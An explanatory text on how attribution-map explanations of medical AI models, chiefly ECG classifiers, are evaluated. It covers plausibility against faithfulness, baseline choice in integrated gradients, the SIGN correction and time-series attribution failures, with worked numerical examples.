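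Kathirgamanathan and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to classify the movements of fishing vessels from nine features, such as speed and path curvature. It was 97% accurate. One attribution method, TreeSHAP, indicated that low curvature counted against the class "forward movement". Two other methods and the rules extracted from the forest indicated that it counted in favour. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues sided with the majority because a vessel travelling forward in a straight line has low curvature.

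Their physical argument about vessels is sound, but the forest could still have learned something odd about curvature. They themselves suggest that TreeSHAP may have picked up a complex interaction between features. The extracted rules are better evidence about the model because they come from the forest's own branches.

Expert knowledge is most clearly useful for catching shortcuts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes how people expect this to work in mammography. A radiologist would probably trust a cancer diagnosis if the map marked tissue they also considered cancerous, and might dismiss the model if it marked something unrelated to cancer. In a well-known case with photographs, attribution maps helped researchers discover that a classifier was relying on a watermark. People can see that a watermark is a bad reason for a classification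 without a theory of faithfulness, and an experiment can then confirm that the classifier relies on it.

Researchers also like expert agreement because it is easy to measure. An expert marks the relevant region, and a program calculates how much of the attribution map falls inside it. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) reports how common this is. Of 181 papers that introduced an explanation method and tested it quantitatively, 68 used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. In a separate study of 25 machine-learning practitioners, 32% chose their explanation method by plausibility.

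### A study that took agreement as reassurance

Sau, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to distinguish two groups of fast heart rhythms that start in the atria, the heart's upper chambers (*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram to distinguish cavotricuspid isthmus dependence from other atrial tachycardia*). In typical atrial flutter, the electrical impulse circles through a strip of tissue called the cavotricuspid isthmus. Doctors can stop it by destroying a line of that tissue with a catheter (ablation), and the first attempt works in more than 90% of patients. Other atrial tachycardias are harder and riskier to treat, so it helps to know the type before treatment.

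The correct answers came from invasive catheter studies rather than doctors' readings of the ECG. The network trained on data from 231 patients and classified 86% of 57 new patients correctly, compared with a median of 79% for nine specialists. The specialists' consensus was right 81% of the time, not significantly different from the network's result.

Sau and colleagues then made gradient maps. These highlighted the P-wave segments, which reflect atrial activity, and not the QRS complex or the T wave, which reflect ventricular activity. They expected this, since both groups of rhythms arise in the atria. They wrote that the result gave "greater confidence that the model could be applied clinically".

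If the maps are faithful, they count against the worry that the network mainly used the shape of the QRS complex. But Sau and colleagues report no separate test of whether the maps are faithful. A map can also easily match the expected region, because that region is large. Flutter waves run continuously through the trace, so most of what lies outside the QRS complex and the T wave counts as atrial activity.

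In one ECG that the network misclassified, the map highlighted the QRS complex, which Sau and colleagues suggest may explain the error. In their other examples of misclassified ECGs, the maps highlighted atrial activity as expected, so a plausible map did not mean that the prediction was right.

The map also could not show what the network was measuring in the atrial waves, as Sau and colleagues acknowledge. The network may have been detecting scars from earlier ablations, which could change those waves. Of the 141 patients with other tachycardias, 94 had already had at least one ablation, compared with 11 of the 147 with typical flutter. Guessing "other tachycardia" for anyone with a previous ablation and "typical flutter" for everyone else, without looking at the ECG, would have been right for about 80% of the patients. A network that detected old scars could produce the same reassuring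 map as one that recognised the path of the current rhythm. Nothing in the study shows that the network did this, but agreement about the location cannot rule it out.

### The case against agreement as a criterion

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether a map showed how the model works would already understand the model and not need the map. Comparing the map with regions that experts marked in advance does not solve the problem. Experts mark what a model should use, but a map has to explain the model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions.

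In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg object to plausibility as a goal, because a person asking for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. They imagine a system in which one component selects a few words from a film review and another classifies the review from those words alone. Developers have trained the selector to choose the words that people would choose. The system receives a review of a film about the history of Iran, in which the reviewer is disappointed only by the film's length. It wrongly classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran". People would avoid giving that word as a reason, so the selector has learned to pass "disappointed" to the classifier instead. Training the selector for plausibility has therefore hidden the system's prejudice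 from the reader, who sees an innocent mistake.

Choosing a method because its maps look plausible can unintentionally have a similar effect. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* compares 16 attribution methods on brain scans, using networks that were right about 89% of the time. Methods whose maps were more plausible on average also gave more "misleading explanations", meaning plausible maps for wrong predictions. This is partly true by definition, since a method that makes all its maps more plausible also makes those for wrong predictions more plausible. The methods also differed in faithfulness, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of plausibility. It does show that a method with a high average plausibility score can still mislead people.

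The same paper includes a proof about teamwork that explains when plausibility helps. Suppose a doctor either accepts the model's answer or decides alone, and accepts more often when the map looks plausible. If plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, the doctor accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate q, and the team's accuracy is:

q × (model's accuracy) + (1 − q) × (doctor's accuracy)

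If the doctor accepts the model's right and wrong answers at the same rate, the team's accuracy is a weighted average of the model's and the doctor's, so it cannot exceed the better one. With invented numbers, if the model is right 85% of the time, the doctor 80%, and the doctor accepts 70% of answers, the team is right 83.5% of the time. If the doctor instead accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the team is right 90.5% of the time. Plausible maps can therefore improve decisions if they accompany right answers more often than wrong ones.

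The evidence on whether the plausibility of an explanation tracks the quality of the model's decisions is mixed. The paper cites an earlier analysis of two medical imaging tasks, which found no significant difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions. Another study, on grading brain tumours, found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and decision quality. Even a strong correlation would not show that the maps accurately reflect how the model reached its decisions.

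Scoring maps by their agreement with experts also penalises faithful maps of models that do something unexpected. A faithful map of the ECG-age network would have scored badly against regions marked by doctors, and so would a map that assigns importance to a suppressor. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a model uses a patient's age, which is unrelated to the disease, only to judge whether a blood pressure reading is high.

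*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* claims that implausible explanations are the really useful ones. This is true when they are faithful to the model, because they can then reveal a flaw in it or lead to a discovery. But an implausible explanation may also be meaningless, and experts can't tell which kind it is from its implausibility alone.

Experts may also expect different explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which discusses explanations that language models give of their own answers, argues that a single human reference is a poor standard because ambiguous tasks can have several valid explanations. Two cardiologists may reach the same diagnosis from different parts of a trace, and an attribution map that matches the parts one of them used will score badly against the parts the other used.

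These objections do not show that faithfulness is enough. Jacovi and Goldberg also studied real text systems that first highlight words and then classify the text using only those words, so the highlights are faithful in a strict sense. They trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews with two possible labels, where guessing gives 50%, it correctly predicted one system's decisions 69% of the time. The positions therefore carried some information about the decisions, although a reader would assume that only the words mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that the system could have used this information, not that it did. They conclude that an explanation must also work in the way its reader takes it to work. A cardiologist who sees the P wave highlighted will assume that the model uses its shape, when it may be using only the wave's timing.

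### How far a match or mismatch should move a belief

An expert's reaction is best treated as evidence whose strength depends on how often a bad map would look good. A worked example with invented numbers makes this concrete. Suppose that 80% of models use the region that clinicians consider relevant and 60% of maps are faithful, whichever kind of model they explain. A faithful map highlights the clinical region exactly when the model uses it, and an unfaithful map highlights it half the time. Among 1,000 models with one map each:

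| Model uses | Map is | Number | Map highlights clinical region | Map highlights something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical region | Faithful | 480 | 480 | 0 |
| Clinical region | Unfaithful | 320 | 160 | 160 |
| Something else | Faithful | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Something else | Unfaithful | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 680 | 320 |

The map agrees with the expert in 680 cases, and in 640 of these the model uses the clinical region. Agreement therefore raises confidence in the model from 80% to 94%, and confidence in the map from 60% to only 71%.

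Disagreement occurs in 320 cases. In half of them, the model uses the clinical region but the map is unfaithful, which is the most common cause of disagreement. Confidence in the model therefore falls from 80% to 50%. The map is faithful in only 120 cases, so confidence in the map falls from 60% to 37.5%. Discarding every model with a strange map would mean losing 160 that use the clinical region. Some of the other 160 may also be worth keeping, because "something else" includes real signs of disease that clinicians do not know.

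The strength of agreement as evidence can be written as a ratio. With p for the share of faithful maps and u for the rate at which unfaithful maps highlight the clinical region, agreement multiplies the odds that the model uses that region by:

[ p + (1 − p)u ] / [ (1 − p)u ]

Here the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which raises odds of 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If no maps are faithful, the ratio is 1, and agreement provides no evidence about the model.

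The results change if unfaithful maps highlight the clinical region 90% of the time, as they might if a developer chose the method because its maps look sensible. Agreement then raises confidence in the model only to 91%, and it lowers confidence in the map from 60% to 57%, because unfaithful maps now highlight the region more often than faithful ones do. Disagreement becomes much more informative. It lowers confidence in the model to 20% and raises confidence in the map to 75%, because an unfaithful map would rarely miss the clinical region.

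Suppressors weaken the evidence from disagreement. Suppose that, for models that use the clinical region, a fifth of the faithful maps mainly highlight a suppressor instead. If the other original numbers stay the same, disagreement lowers confidence in the model only to 62%.

Nobody knows these percentages for a real ECG model. But the example shows that before an expert is reassured by a map, they should ask how often the same method would have highlighted that region for a model that ignores it.

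### What wrong explanations do to trust

People usually look at an attribution map without calculating odds. Experiments suggest that their trust depends heavily on whether the explanation looks reasonable and less on whether it is correct, which they often cannot judge.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* reanalyses an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours as high or low from 25 scans. They gave their own answer, saw a model's answer with a heat map, and made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 final decisions that agreed with the model and 3.82 for the 95 that did not, a statistically significant difference.

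The paper presents this as indirect evidence that plausible maps make doctors more likely to accept a model's answer. The causation could also run the other way, because a surgeon who already agrees with the model may judge its map more favorably. Many surgeons would also have given the same answer without the model. The analysis adjusted for how easy each scan was, but this does not remove either problem.

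Lakkaraju and Bastani manipulated the explanations directly. In their experiment, which the same paper summarises, 47 law students saw explanations that concealed the unfairness of a model for bail decisions. These explanations increased the students' trust in the model.

An explanation can raise trust even when it contains no information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) call such explanations "placebic" in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. They describe a small study by Eiband and colleagues in which empty explanations in a food recommendation app increased users' trust about as much as real ones.

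In their own chess experiment, online participants solved up to ten practice puzzles with advice from a program, then five test puzzles. One group received only recommended moves. A second also received empty explanations, such as that the move was the most advantageous one, which the recommendation already implied. A third received useful explanations, such as that the pawn move attacked the king and a rook at once. Everyone then rated nine statements on a seven-point scale. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that most explanations increase satisfaction regardless of their quality. However, the empty explanations were true, and satisfaction is not the same as trust, so the experiment provides little evidence about false explanations.

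Some explanations do reduce trust. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Nourani and colleagues in which explanations that contradicted users' expectations made them think the model was less accurate. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three studies in which even incorrect explanations increased trust, including the one with law students, and two in which nonsensical or less correct explanations could reduce it.

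These results are compatible if a false explanation reduces trust only when people can see that something is wrong with it. They have no reason to doubt one that sounds sensible. The physicians who lost confidence in the network that infers sex from an ECG fit this pattern, since the maps looked inconsistent to them. If this account is right, an unfaithful map that highlights the R peak will increase a cardiologist's trust, and a faithful map that highlights a flat stretch will reduce it.

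The studies affect how to test whether attribution maps help. Shymanski and colleagues object to the usual comparison with a group that gets no explanation, because almost any explanation will do better than none. They propose empty explanations as the baseline instead. For an ECG, an empty explanation would be a map that only colours the trace by its height.

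## Maps that follow the height of the signal

Some widely used attribution methods give high scores to the tall parts of an ECG trace and low scores to the flat parts, even when the diagnosis depends on a flat part. Much of this pattern comes from the methods' formulas, regardless of what the model has learned.

### Why low stretches get little credit

Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by a reading's distance from the baseline, so it gives more weight to distant readings, as *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) points out. The usual baseline for time series is zero, according to *TIMING* (2025), which proposes a variant of the method for such data. With a zero baseline, the distance is the reading itself, so a reading near zero gets a score near zero unless the slope is very steep.

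An ECG is near zero for most of each beat. The R peak often reaches about 1 millivolt, while a shift of 0.1 or 0.2 millivolts in the ST segment can be a sign of a heart attack. If the model's output had the same slope with respect to both, multiplying slope by signal height would give the R peak five or ten times the attribution.

Gradient times input and LRP have the same weakness, although the user never chooses a baseline. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) note in *Carefully choose the baseline* that the standard forms of both methods fix the baseline at zero. A reading of zero therefore gets no attribution, even if the model responded to that zero.

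Atrioventricular (AV) block is a delay in the signal between the heart's upper and lower chambers. Doctors diagnose it when the PR interval lasts longer than 200 milliseconds. The interval is nearly flat apart from the small P wave, so a model that measures its length has to use the flat readings. But an attribution method with a zero baseline assigns those readings almost no importance.

Attribution maps for photographs have a similar problem. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) reports that maps made with a black baseline mostly failed to highlight dark objects. Sarpong and Commey describe such maps as confusing "important to the model" with "not equal to zero".

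One reason to use zero anyway is that the scores account for nearly the whole output when an all-zero input produces an output near zero. That output is exactly zero for every class in a network without constant terms whose nonlinearities pass through the origin, and Ancona and colleagues note that it is often close to zero in other networks too. They call zero a reasonable but arbitrary choice.

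### One heartbeat, two baselines

Suppose a model adds the height of the R peak and the level of the ST segment, with equal weight. A patient's values are 1.0 and 0.2 millivolts, so the output is 1.2. A healthy beat has values of 1.0 and 0.0.

| Baseline (R peak, ST) | Question | Credit to R peak | Credit to ST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (0.0, 0.0) | Why is the output 1.2 and not 0? | 1.0 (83%) | 0.2 (17%) |
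| Healthy beat (1.0, 0.0) | Why is the output 1.2 and not 1.0? | 0.0 (0%) | 0.2 (100%) |

Both answers are correct. Most of the output comes from the R peak, but a healthy person has the same R peak, so it cannot explain what is unusual about this patient. Most software gives the first answer, but a cardiologist who asks why the model raised an alarm wants the second.

Even if a model gave much more weight to the ST segment than to the R peak, a map with a zero baseline would not show it. If the ST level had five times the weight of the R peak, both would get a credit of 1.0.

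The credits computed with a zero baseline also depend on how the data is stored. Suppose the recording software adds 1.0 to every reading, and the model subtracts 2.0 from the sum to compensate. The model's output for the patient is still 1.2, but the credits are now 2.0 and 1.2. The ST segment's share rises from 17% to 37.5%, even though the patient and the diagnosis are the same.

The choice of baseline matters as much in trained networks. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network on simulated climate data to estimate the underlying global temperature from a map of a single year's temperatures. Its estimate for 2022 was 15.4°C. With a baseline of 0°C everywhere, the credit went mainly to the band between 55°S and 55°N. When the baseline was the average map for 1850–1880, for which the network's output was 14.1°C, credit for the remaining 1.3°C went to regions such as the Himalayas, which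 had received little credit with the 0°C baseline. Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) sees an advantage in methods with an explicit baseline, because choosing one makes clear what question is being asked. A good baseline is hard to find. Mamalakis and colleagues argue that a classifier needs only one, which should contain no information about any class. Sundararajan and colleagues likewise recommend a baseline with no signal at all. But a flat ECG does contain information, since it suggests that the heart has stopped or an electrode has come off. The mean of many ECGs is no better unless someone aligns the beats first, because peaks at different times average out to a nearly flat line.

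### A resting heartbeat as the baseline

In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) argue that a zero baseline is meaningless for an ECG because no state of the body produces one. They recorded 54 people during seven activities, from sitting to running, and used a network that recognised the activity with 98.5% accuracy. They used the ECG recorded during sitting as the baseline for integrated gradients, because cardiologists compare a trace with a normal or resting one.

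The two recordings have to line up. In the two-number example, suppose the healthy beat is out of step, so that its R peak lines up with the patient's ST segment and its flat ST segment with the patient's R peak. The baseline becomes (0.0, 1.0), and the credits become 1.0 for the R peak and −0.8 for the ST segment. These still add up to the correct total of 0.2, so checking completeness would not reveal that the map is wrong. Getnet and colleagues therefore shift the resting ECG by up to one heartbeat and keep the position where it best matches the other trace.

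The QRS complex then got consistently low scores, while the areas around the P and T waves got high ones. Getnet and colleagues find this plausible because exertion changes the P and T waves more than the QRS complex. That may be right, but the formula now multiplies by the signal's difference from rest instead of its height. If the QRS complex looks the same at rest and on the stairs, that difference is close to zero, and the QRS complex would score low even if the network relied on it. Sliding the baseline also cannot correct for a faster heart rate, so when someone is running, only some of the beats can line up, and some of the scores may still come from misalignment.

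### The R peak in trained ECG networks

*Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Wagner, Mehari and colleagues, 2023) looked for this bias by training networks on tasks where the relevant part of the trace is obvious. The networks estimated the height of the P wave, the R peak or the T wave from PTB-XL recordings. Two network designs and three tasks gave six tests. An attribution method passed a test if its highest scores, averaged over many beats, fell around the wave that the network was measuring.

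Integrated gradients and LRP put the largest share of their scores on the R peak even when the network was estimating the height of the P or T wave. Grad-CAM behaved similarly. Only the size of the plain gradient, which is not multiplied by the input, passed all six tests.

Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that a network might use the R peak as a reference point for locating other parts of the beat, in which case the peak would deserve some attribution. But the plain gradients of the same networks were largest elsewhere, so the networks' outputs were not most sensitive to the R peak. Grad-CAM does not multiply by the raw signal, so its failure needs a different explanation. It multiplies by the activations of the last convolutional layer, which may be larger near a tall spike.

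### Thirteen methods against clinical guidelines

In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) tested the bias on real diagnoses. They trained four classifiers on PTB-XL, one each for AV block, ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart muscle), right bundle branch block and left bundle branch block. The bundle branch blocks are conduction faults that widen and reshape the QRS complex. On held-out recordings, the classifiers had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99.

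Two cardiologists turned clinical guidelines on where to look for each condition into masks, which mark the relevant part of a standard heartbeat. The mask for AV block covers the PR interval, the mask for ischaemia covers the ST segment, and both bundle branch blocks share a mask over the QRS complex. A method that favours tall parts of the signal should therefore do well on the bundle branch blocks and badly on the other two conditions.

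They applied 13 gradient-based methods to the patients whom each classifier had correctly identified as having the condition. From every recording they took two heartbeats, stretched or squeezed each to 500 time steps, and kept only the positive scores, which support the diagnosis. They then added up the scores over all beats and all 12 leads:

Coverage = 100 × (positive scores inside the mask) / (all positive scores)

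A random map would have some coverage too, and more of it when the mask is wide. Normalised coverage corrects for this:

Normalised coverage = 100 × (coverage − random coverage) / (100 − random coverage)

Normalised coverage is 0 for a map no better than chance, 100 for a map entirely inside the mask, and negative for a map that avoids the mask. For ischaemia, random maps had 38.1% coverage. LRP-ε put only 4.6% of its scores on the ST segment, so its normalised coverage was (4.6 − 38.1) / (100 − 38.1), or about −54%. The same method with the SIGN correction, described below, put 63.8% there, which gives a normalised coverage of 41.5%.

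They also measured the rank correlation between the size of each score and the size of the reading, which is 1 when both put the points in the same order. The table gives the average correlation and normalised coverage for seven of the methods, and for a map that just copies the signal.

| Method | Correlation with height | AV block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
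|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε with SIGN | 0.16 | 56.7% | 41.5% | 80.9% | 63.7% |
| Gradient × SIGN | 0.08 | 47.7% | 22.8% | 60.4% | 50.5% |
| Gradient times input | 0.57 | 34.7% | 15.5% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Gradient | 0.07 | 45.4% | −8.6% | 53.1% | 55.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | −9.0% | −14.6% | 94.4% | 71.5% |
| DeepSHAP | 0.32 | 36.9% | −37.7% | 86.9% | 90.6% |
| LRP-ε | 0.67 | 24.9% | −54.0% | 95.6% | 91.0% |
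| Copy of the signal | 1.00 | −33.1% | −4.8% | 42.3% | 21.5% |

Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance on at least one condition, and ischaemia was the worst condition for 12 of the 13. These failures can be missed if scores are averaged across conditions. DeepSHAP, for example, had the sixth-highest average but the second-lowest score when each method was judged on its worst condition. Gumpfer and colleagues rank methods by their worst condition because a hospital would choose one method and use it for every patient, whatever their condition.

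The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because multiplying by the reading produces a correlation with its size whatever the model does, as Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge for gradient times input. Stronger evidence is that the methods that multiply by the input produced similar-looking maps for all four classifiers, even though the classifiers detect different things.

High scores on the bundle branch blocks may also overstate how well these methods work. Doctors recognise the blocks by the width and shape of the QRS complex, but several methods assign nearly all their attribution to the R peak. The mask covers the whole complex, so a map that highlights the R peak in every patient still gets a high score.

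The results for AV block fit the simple account less well. Gumpfer and colleagues write that the methods that multiply by the input gave the PR interval essentially no credit. That roughly describes integrated gradients, which put 28.1% of its scores there, below the 34.0% expected by chance. But LRP-ε put 50.4% there and gradient times input 56.9%. The P wave lies inside this mask and may have attracted some of that credit.

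Multiplication by the input alone also cannot explain the 4.6% for LRP-ε, because gradient times input put 47.7% on the ST segment of the same recordings. The term ε may be partly responsible. LRP-ε adds it to the denominator when dividing up the credit, to avoid dividing by nearly zero. A large ε can absorb the credit for weak contributions, and although developers often make it tiny, Gumpfer and colleagues set it to half a standard deviation. They themselves suggest that subtracting a baseline does more harm than multiplying by the input, but with a baseline of zero there would be nothing to subtract.

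### The SIGN correction

SIGN stands for "Sign-based Improvement of Gradient-based explaNations". Gumpfer (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Structural Changes in Myocardium*, describes how the idea arose after early experiments revealed biases in existing methods. The developers tried it on images first and on ECGs later. It replaces the reading in the formula with its sign:

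Gradient × SIGN = sign(xₜ) × ∂f/∂xₜ

The sign is +1 for a positive reading and −1 for a negative one. In the two-number example, both readings are positive and both slopes are 1, so the R peak and the ST segment each get a score of 1. The software's PyPI page, *Extended variant of ZeNNit with SIGNed explanations*, lists a second form that uses LRP-ε for most of the network and applies the sign only at the input layer.

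Keeping the sign of the input is useful when a low reading is evidence for the diagnosis. Suppose a model detects a depressed ST segment with f = −ST, and the patient's ST level is −0.2. The gradient is −1, which looks like evidence against the diagnosis. Gradient × SIGN is (−1) × (−1) = 1, which correctly marks the depression as evidence for the diagnosis.

One drawback is that the scores no longer add up to a change in output (in the first example they total 2, while the output is 1.2), so they are not amounts of credit. Height also stops mattering, so a reading of 0.001 gets the same score as a reading of 1.0 if the slopes are equal. On a flat stretch that hovers around zero, tiny noise flips the sign from one point to the next.

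The size of the improvement depends on the method. For LRP-ε, SIGN raised the share on the ST segment from 4.6% to 63.8%, the largest contrast in the study. For gradient times input, SIGN raised it only from 47.7% to 52.2% and lowered coverage on both bundle branch blocks.

Gradient × SIGN also did better on ischaemia than the plain gradient (52.2% against 32.8%). Multiplying by +1 or −1 can change only the sign of a score, so the two maps differ only in which points count as positive. The study discards negative scores, so the plain gradient may have lost credit wherever the ST segment was depressed. Wagner and colleagues ignored the sign when they found the plain gradient most reliable, so the two studies conflict less than their rankings suggest.

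Gumpfer and colleagues disclose that SIGN is their own method, and they have published their code. When they widened or narrowed the masks by up to 20 of the 500 time steps at each edge, LRP-ε with SIGN still always had the best worst-case score. With the widest masks, several methods that follow height also rose above chance, because the mask for the ST segment then included part of the QRS complex.

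### Does the model use the ST segment?

Coverage measures plausibility, and Gumpfer and colleagues did not test whether any of the maps were faithful. They assume that each classifier has learned roughly the guideline pattern that doctors use, because it identifies the condition accurately and they examine only its correct detections. They also cite an earlier study in which the same kind of network concentrated on the leads that guidelines recommend, but that evidence came from attribution methods too.

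An accurate classifier could use parts of the signal outside the mask. Ischaemia can change the T wave as well as the ST segment, but the mask ends where the T wave begins. Several methods with low coverage highlighted R peaks and T waves. If the classifier relied mainly on the T wave, highlighting the T wave would be faithful, and a map concentrated on the ST segment would be misleading. Gumpfer and colleagues accept that their masks leave out some clinically relevant details.

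The comparison's main strength is that every method explained the same classifier on the same recordings. The gap between 4.6% and 63.8% must therefore come from the methods, so a blank ST segment on one map does not establish that the classifier ignored that segment.

They also argue that methods that disagree about one model cannot all track it equally well. The two-number example contradicts this, because the ST segment gets 17% of the credit with a zero baseline, 50% with Gradient × SIGN and 100% with a healthy baseline, and all three results describe the same model correctly. Comparing methods on one classifier shows that the choice of method matters, but not which map is closer to what the classifier does. If all 13 methods had highlighted the same place outside the mask, the comparison could not have shown whether the model used a shortcut or the methods shared a bias.

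Each score in a zero-baseline map is a height multiplied by a slope, so a high score on the R peak may mean only that the peak is tall. A high score on a low stretch is more informative, because it means that the output responds strongly to that stretch, at least somewhere between the baseline and the actual trace.

A more direct check would be to alter the ST segment and see whether the model's output changes. Gumpfer and colleagues deliberately avoided such tests. An ECG with a piece removed or replaced may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output could change because the trace is unusual rather than because the model relied on that piece.

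## Correlated time points and unrealistic inputs

Gumpfer and colleagues were right to worry about altering an ECG, because the readings in a time series depend on one another. A hospital ECG often takes 500 readings a second, and two readings 2 milliseconds apart are usually almost equal. Statisticians call this dependence on earlier values in the same series autocorrelation. It makes it unclear which point deserves credit for a prediction, because several points carry the same information. Deleting or replacing one point also breaks its relationship with its neighbours, which can create an off-distribution input, one unlike anything in the model's training data.

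### Why neighbouring points share credit

Suppose two neighbouring readings are always equal. A model that outputs the first, a model that outputs the second and a model that outputs their average will agree on every recording, so we cannot tell from the predictions which model training has produced. Their gradients, however, are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). A map may therefore highlight one point and not its neighbour for reasons that have no medical significance. This could be one source of the very high scores next to very low ones that Schlegel and Keim describe.

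Removing a single point is a poor way to find out what it contributed. If a patient's temperature jumps to 39 degrees and stays there, deleting the first high reading leaves the model with all the later ones. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* that a method has to take the later readings of the same channel into account.

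Replacing a point with an arbitrary value can have the opposite effect and change the output too much. A few zeros in the middle of a T wave produce two vertical edges, which a network trained to find sharp deflections might treat as a spike. Using real values from elsewhere in the data does not always help. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, planted spikes in series with an upward trend. A real value from the start of such a series would be unrealistically low at the end. Methods that replaced readings with random values gave noisy maps, which Tonekaboni and colleagues attribute to unlikely inputs.

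### Two points, three models

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a paper from July, reduces the problem to two readings, x₁ and x₂, and a model that uses them to forecast a third. In its first scenario, the second reading depends on the first plus random noise, and there are two models to compare:

x₂ = δx₁ + noise

f₁ = βx₂

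f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁

The model f₁ ignores x₁, but x₁ still predicts its output because x₁ predicts x₂. If δ = ½ and β = 1, a patient whose first reading is 2 above average will have a second reading about 1 above average, so the output of f₁ will be about 1 higher. A method that measures only how the expected output varies with x₁ will attribute this increase to x₁.

If f₂ instead has γ = −1, its expected output for the same patient is about 1 lower than average. A method that records only the size of the change then gives x₁ the same score under both models, although only f₂ uses x₁. The scores match whenever γ = −2βδ.

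The second scenario removes the noise, so that x₂ = δx₁ exactly, and compares f₁ with a third model:

f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

The bracket is zero for every real input, so f₁ and f₃ give the same output on all real inputs. But the gradient of f₃ with respect to x₁ is −γδ everywhere. With γ = ½ and the other values as before, f₃ = 1.5x₂ − 0.25x₁. For the real input (2, 1), both models output 1. If the first reading is replaced with zero, f₁ still outputs 1, but f₃ outputs 1.5. The two models differ only on inputs like (0, 1), which never occur in real data.

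The paper proposes two conditions for a good attribution method:

- **On-manifold evaluation:** the scores depend only on how the model behaves on data that can really occur (the "manifold"). Two models that agree on all such data must get the same scores.
- **Conditional separation:** a point scores zero if it provides no further information about the model's output once all the other inputs are known.

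By these standards, x₁ should score zero under f₁ and f₃ and above zero under f₂.

The conditions are part of a broader criterion called DAG-faithfulness. A directed acyclic graph (DAG) has nodes joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. In the paper, a model's graph has an arrow from an input point to a forecast if the two remain statistically dependent given all the other inputs and forecasts. An attribution method's graph has an arrow from every input point whose average score exceeds some threshold. The method is DAG-faithful if both graphs imply exactly the same independencies.

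The table gives the paper's scores for x₁. TimeSHAP and ShapTime adapt Shapley values to sequences, TS-MULE fits a simple model to the effects of altering segments, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The last three methods in the table, explained below, are designed to use more realistic replacements.

| Method | f₁ (should be 0) | f₂ (should be above 0) | f₃ (should be 0) |
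|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

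The first eight methods all assign importance to x₁ under f₃. FIT and WinIT avoid this error, but they also assign x₁ no importance under f₂, which actually uses it. Dynamask is correct under f₁, f₂ and f₃, but only by a margin of 0.01, and a score of that size counts as a failure for TS-MULE under f₁.

These are hand-written formulas with two inputs. One counterexample is enough to show that a method can fail, but it doesn't show how often trained networks behave like f₃. The paper calls its proposition about the four SHAP-like and segment-based methods a conjecture, then treats the scores in the table as proof. It also argues that SHAP must credit x₁ under f₁, but its own score of 0.00 for KernelSHAP contradicts this. That argument applies to methods that use x₁ to guess the missing x₂, whereas KernelSHAP normally fills in x₂ without regard to x₁.

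The two conditions also have odd consequences. When x₂ = δx₁ exactly, x₁ determines x₂, so conditional separation requires a score of zero for x₂ as well as x₁, even though the output varies from patient to patient. The model βδx₁, which uses only the first reading, agrees on all real data with f₁, which uses only the second. On-manifold evaluation therefore requires the two models to have the same map. The paper has no method that meets both conditions in general, and describes finding one as the central open problem.

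### Should a map depend only on realistic data?

The argument for using realistic data is that training does little to determine how a model behaves on impossible inputs. The bracket in f₃ is zero throughout the training data, so every value of γ fits the data equally well. With γ = 100, the gradient with respect to x₁ would be −50, but each patient's prediction would stay the same. A map that depends on γ therefore does little to help a cardiologist understand why the model flagged a patient.

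However, f₃ does depend on x₁, and inputs that never occur today may become common when a sensor fails or a hospital buys a new machine. In the example above, if an electrode comes loose and x₁ drops to zero, f₁ is unaffected but the output of f₃ is 50% too high. An engineer choosing between the two models would want to know this, but a map that assigns x₁ zero attribution in both models would not show it.

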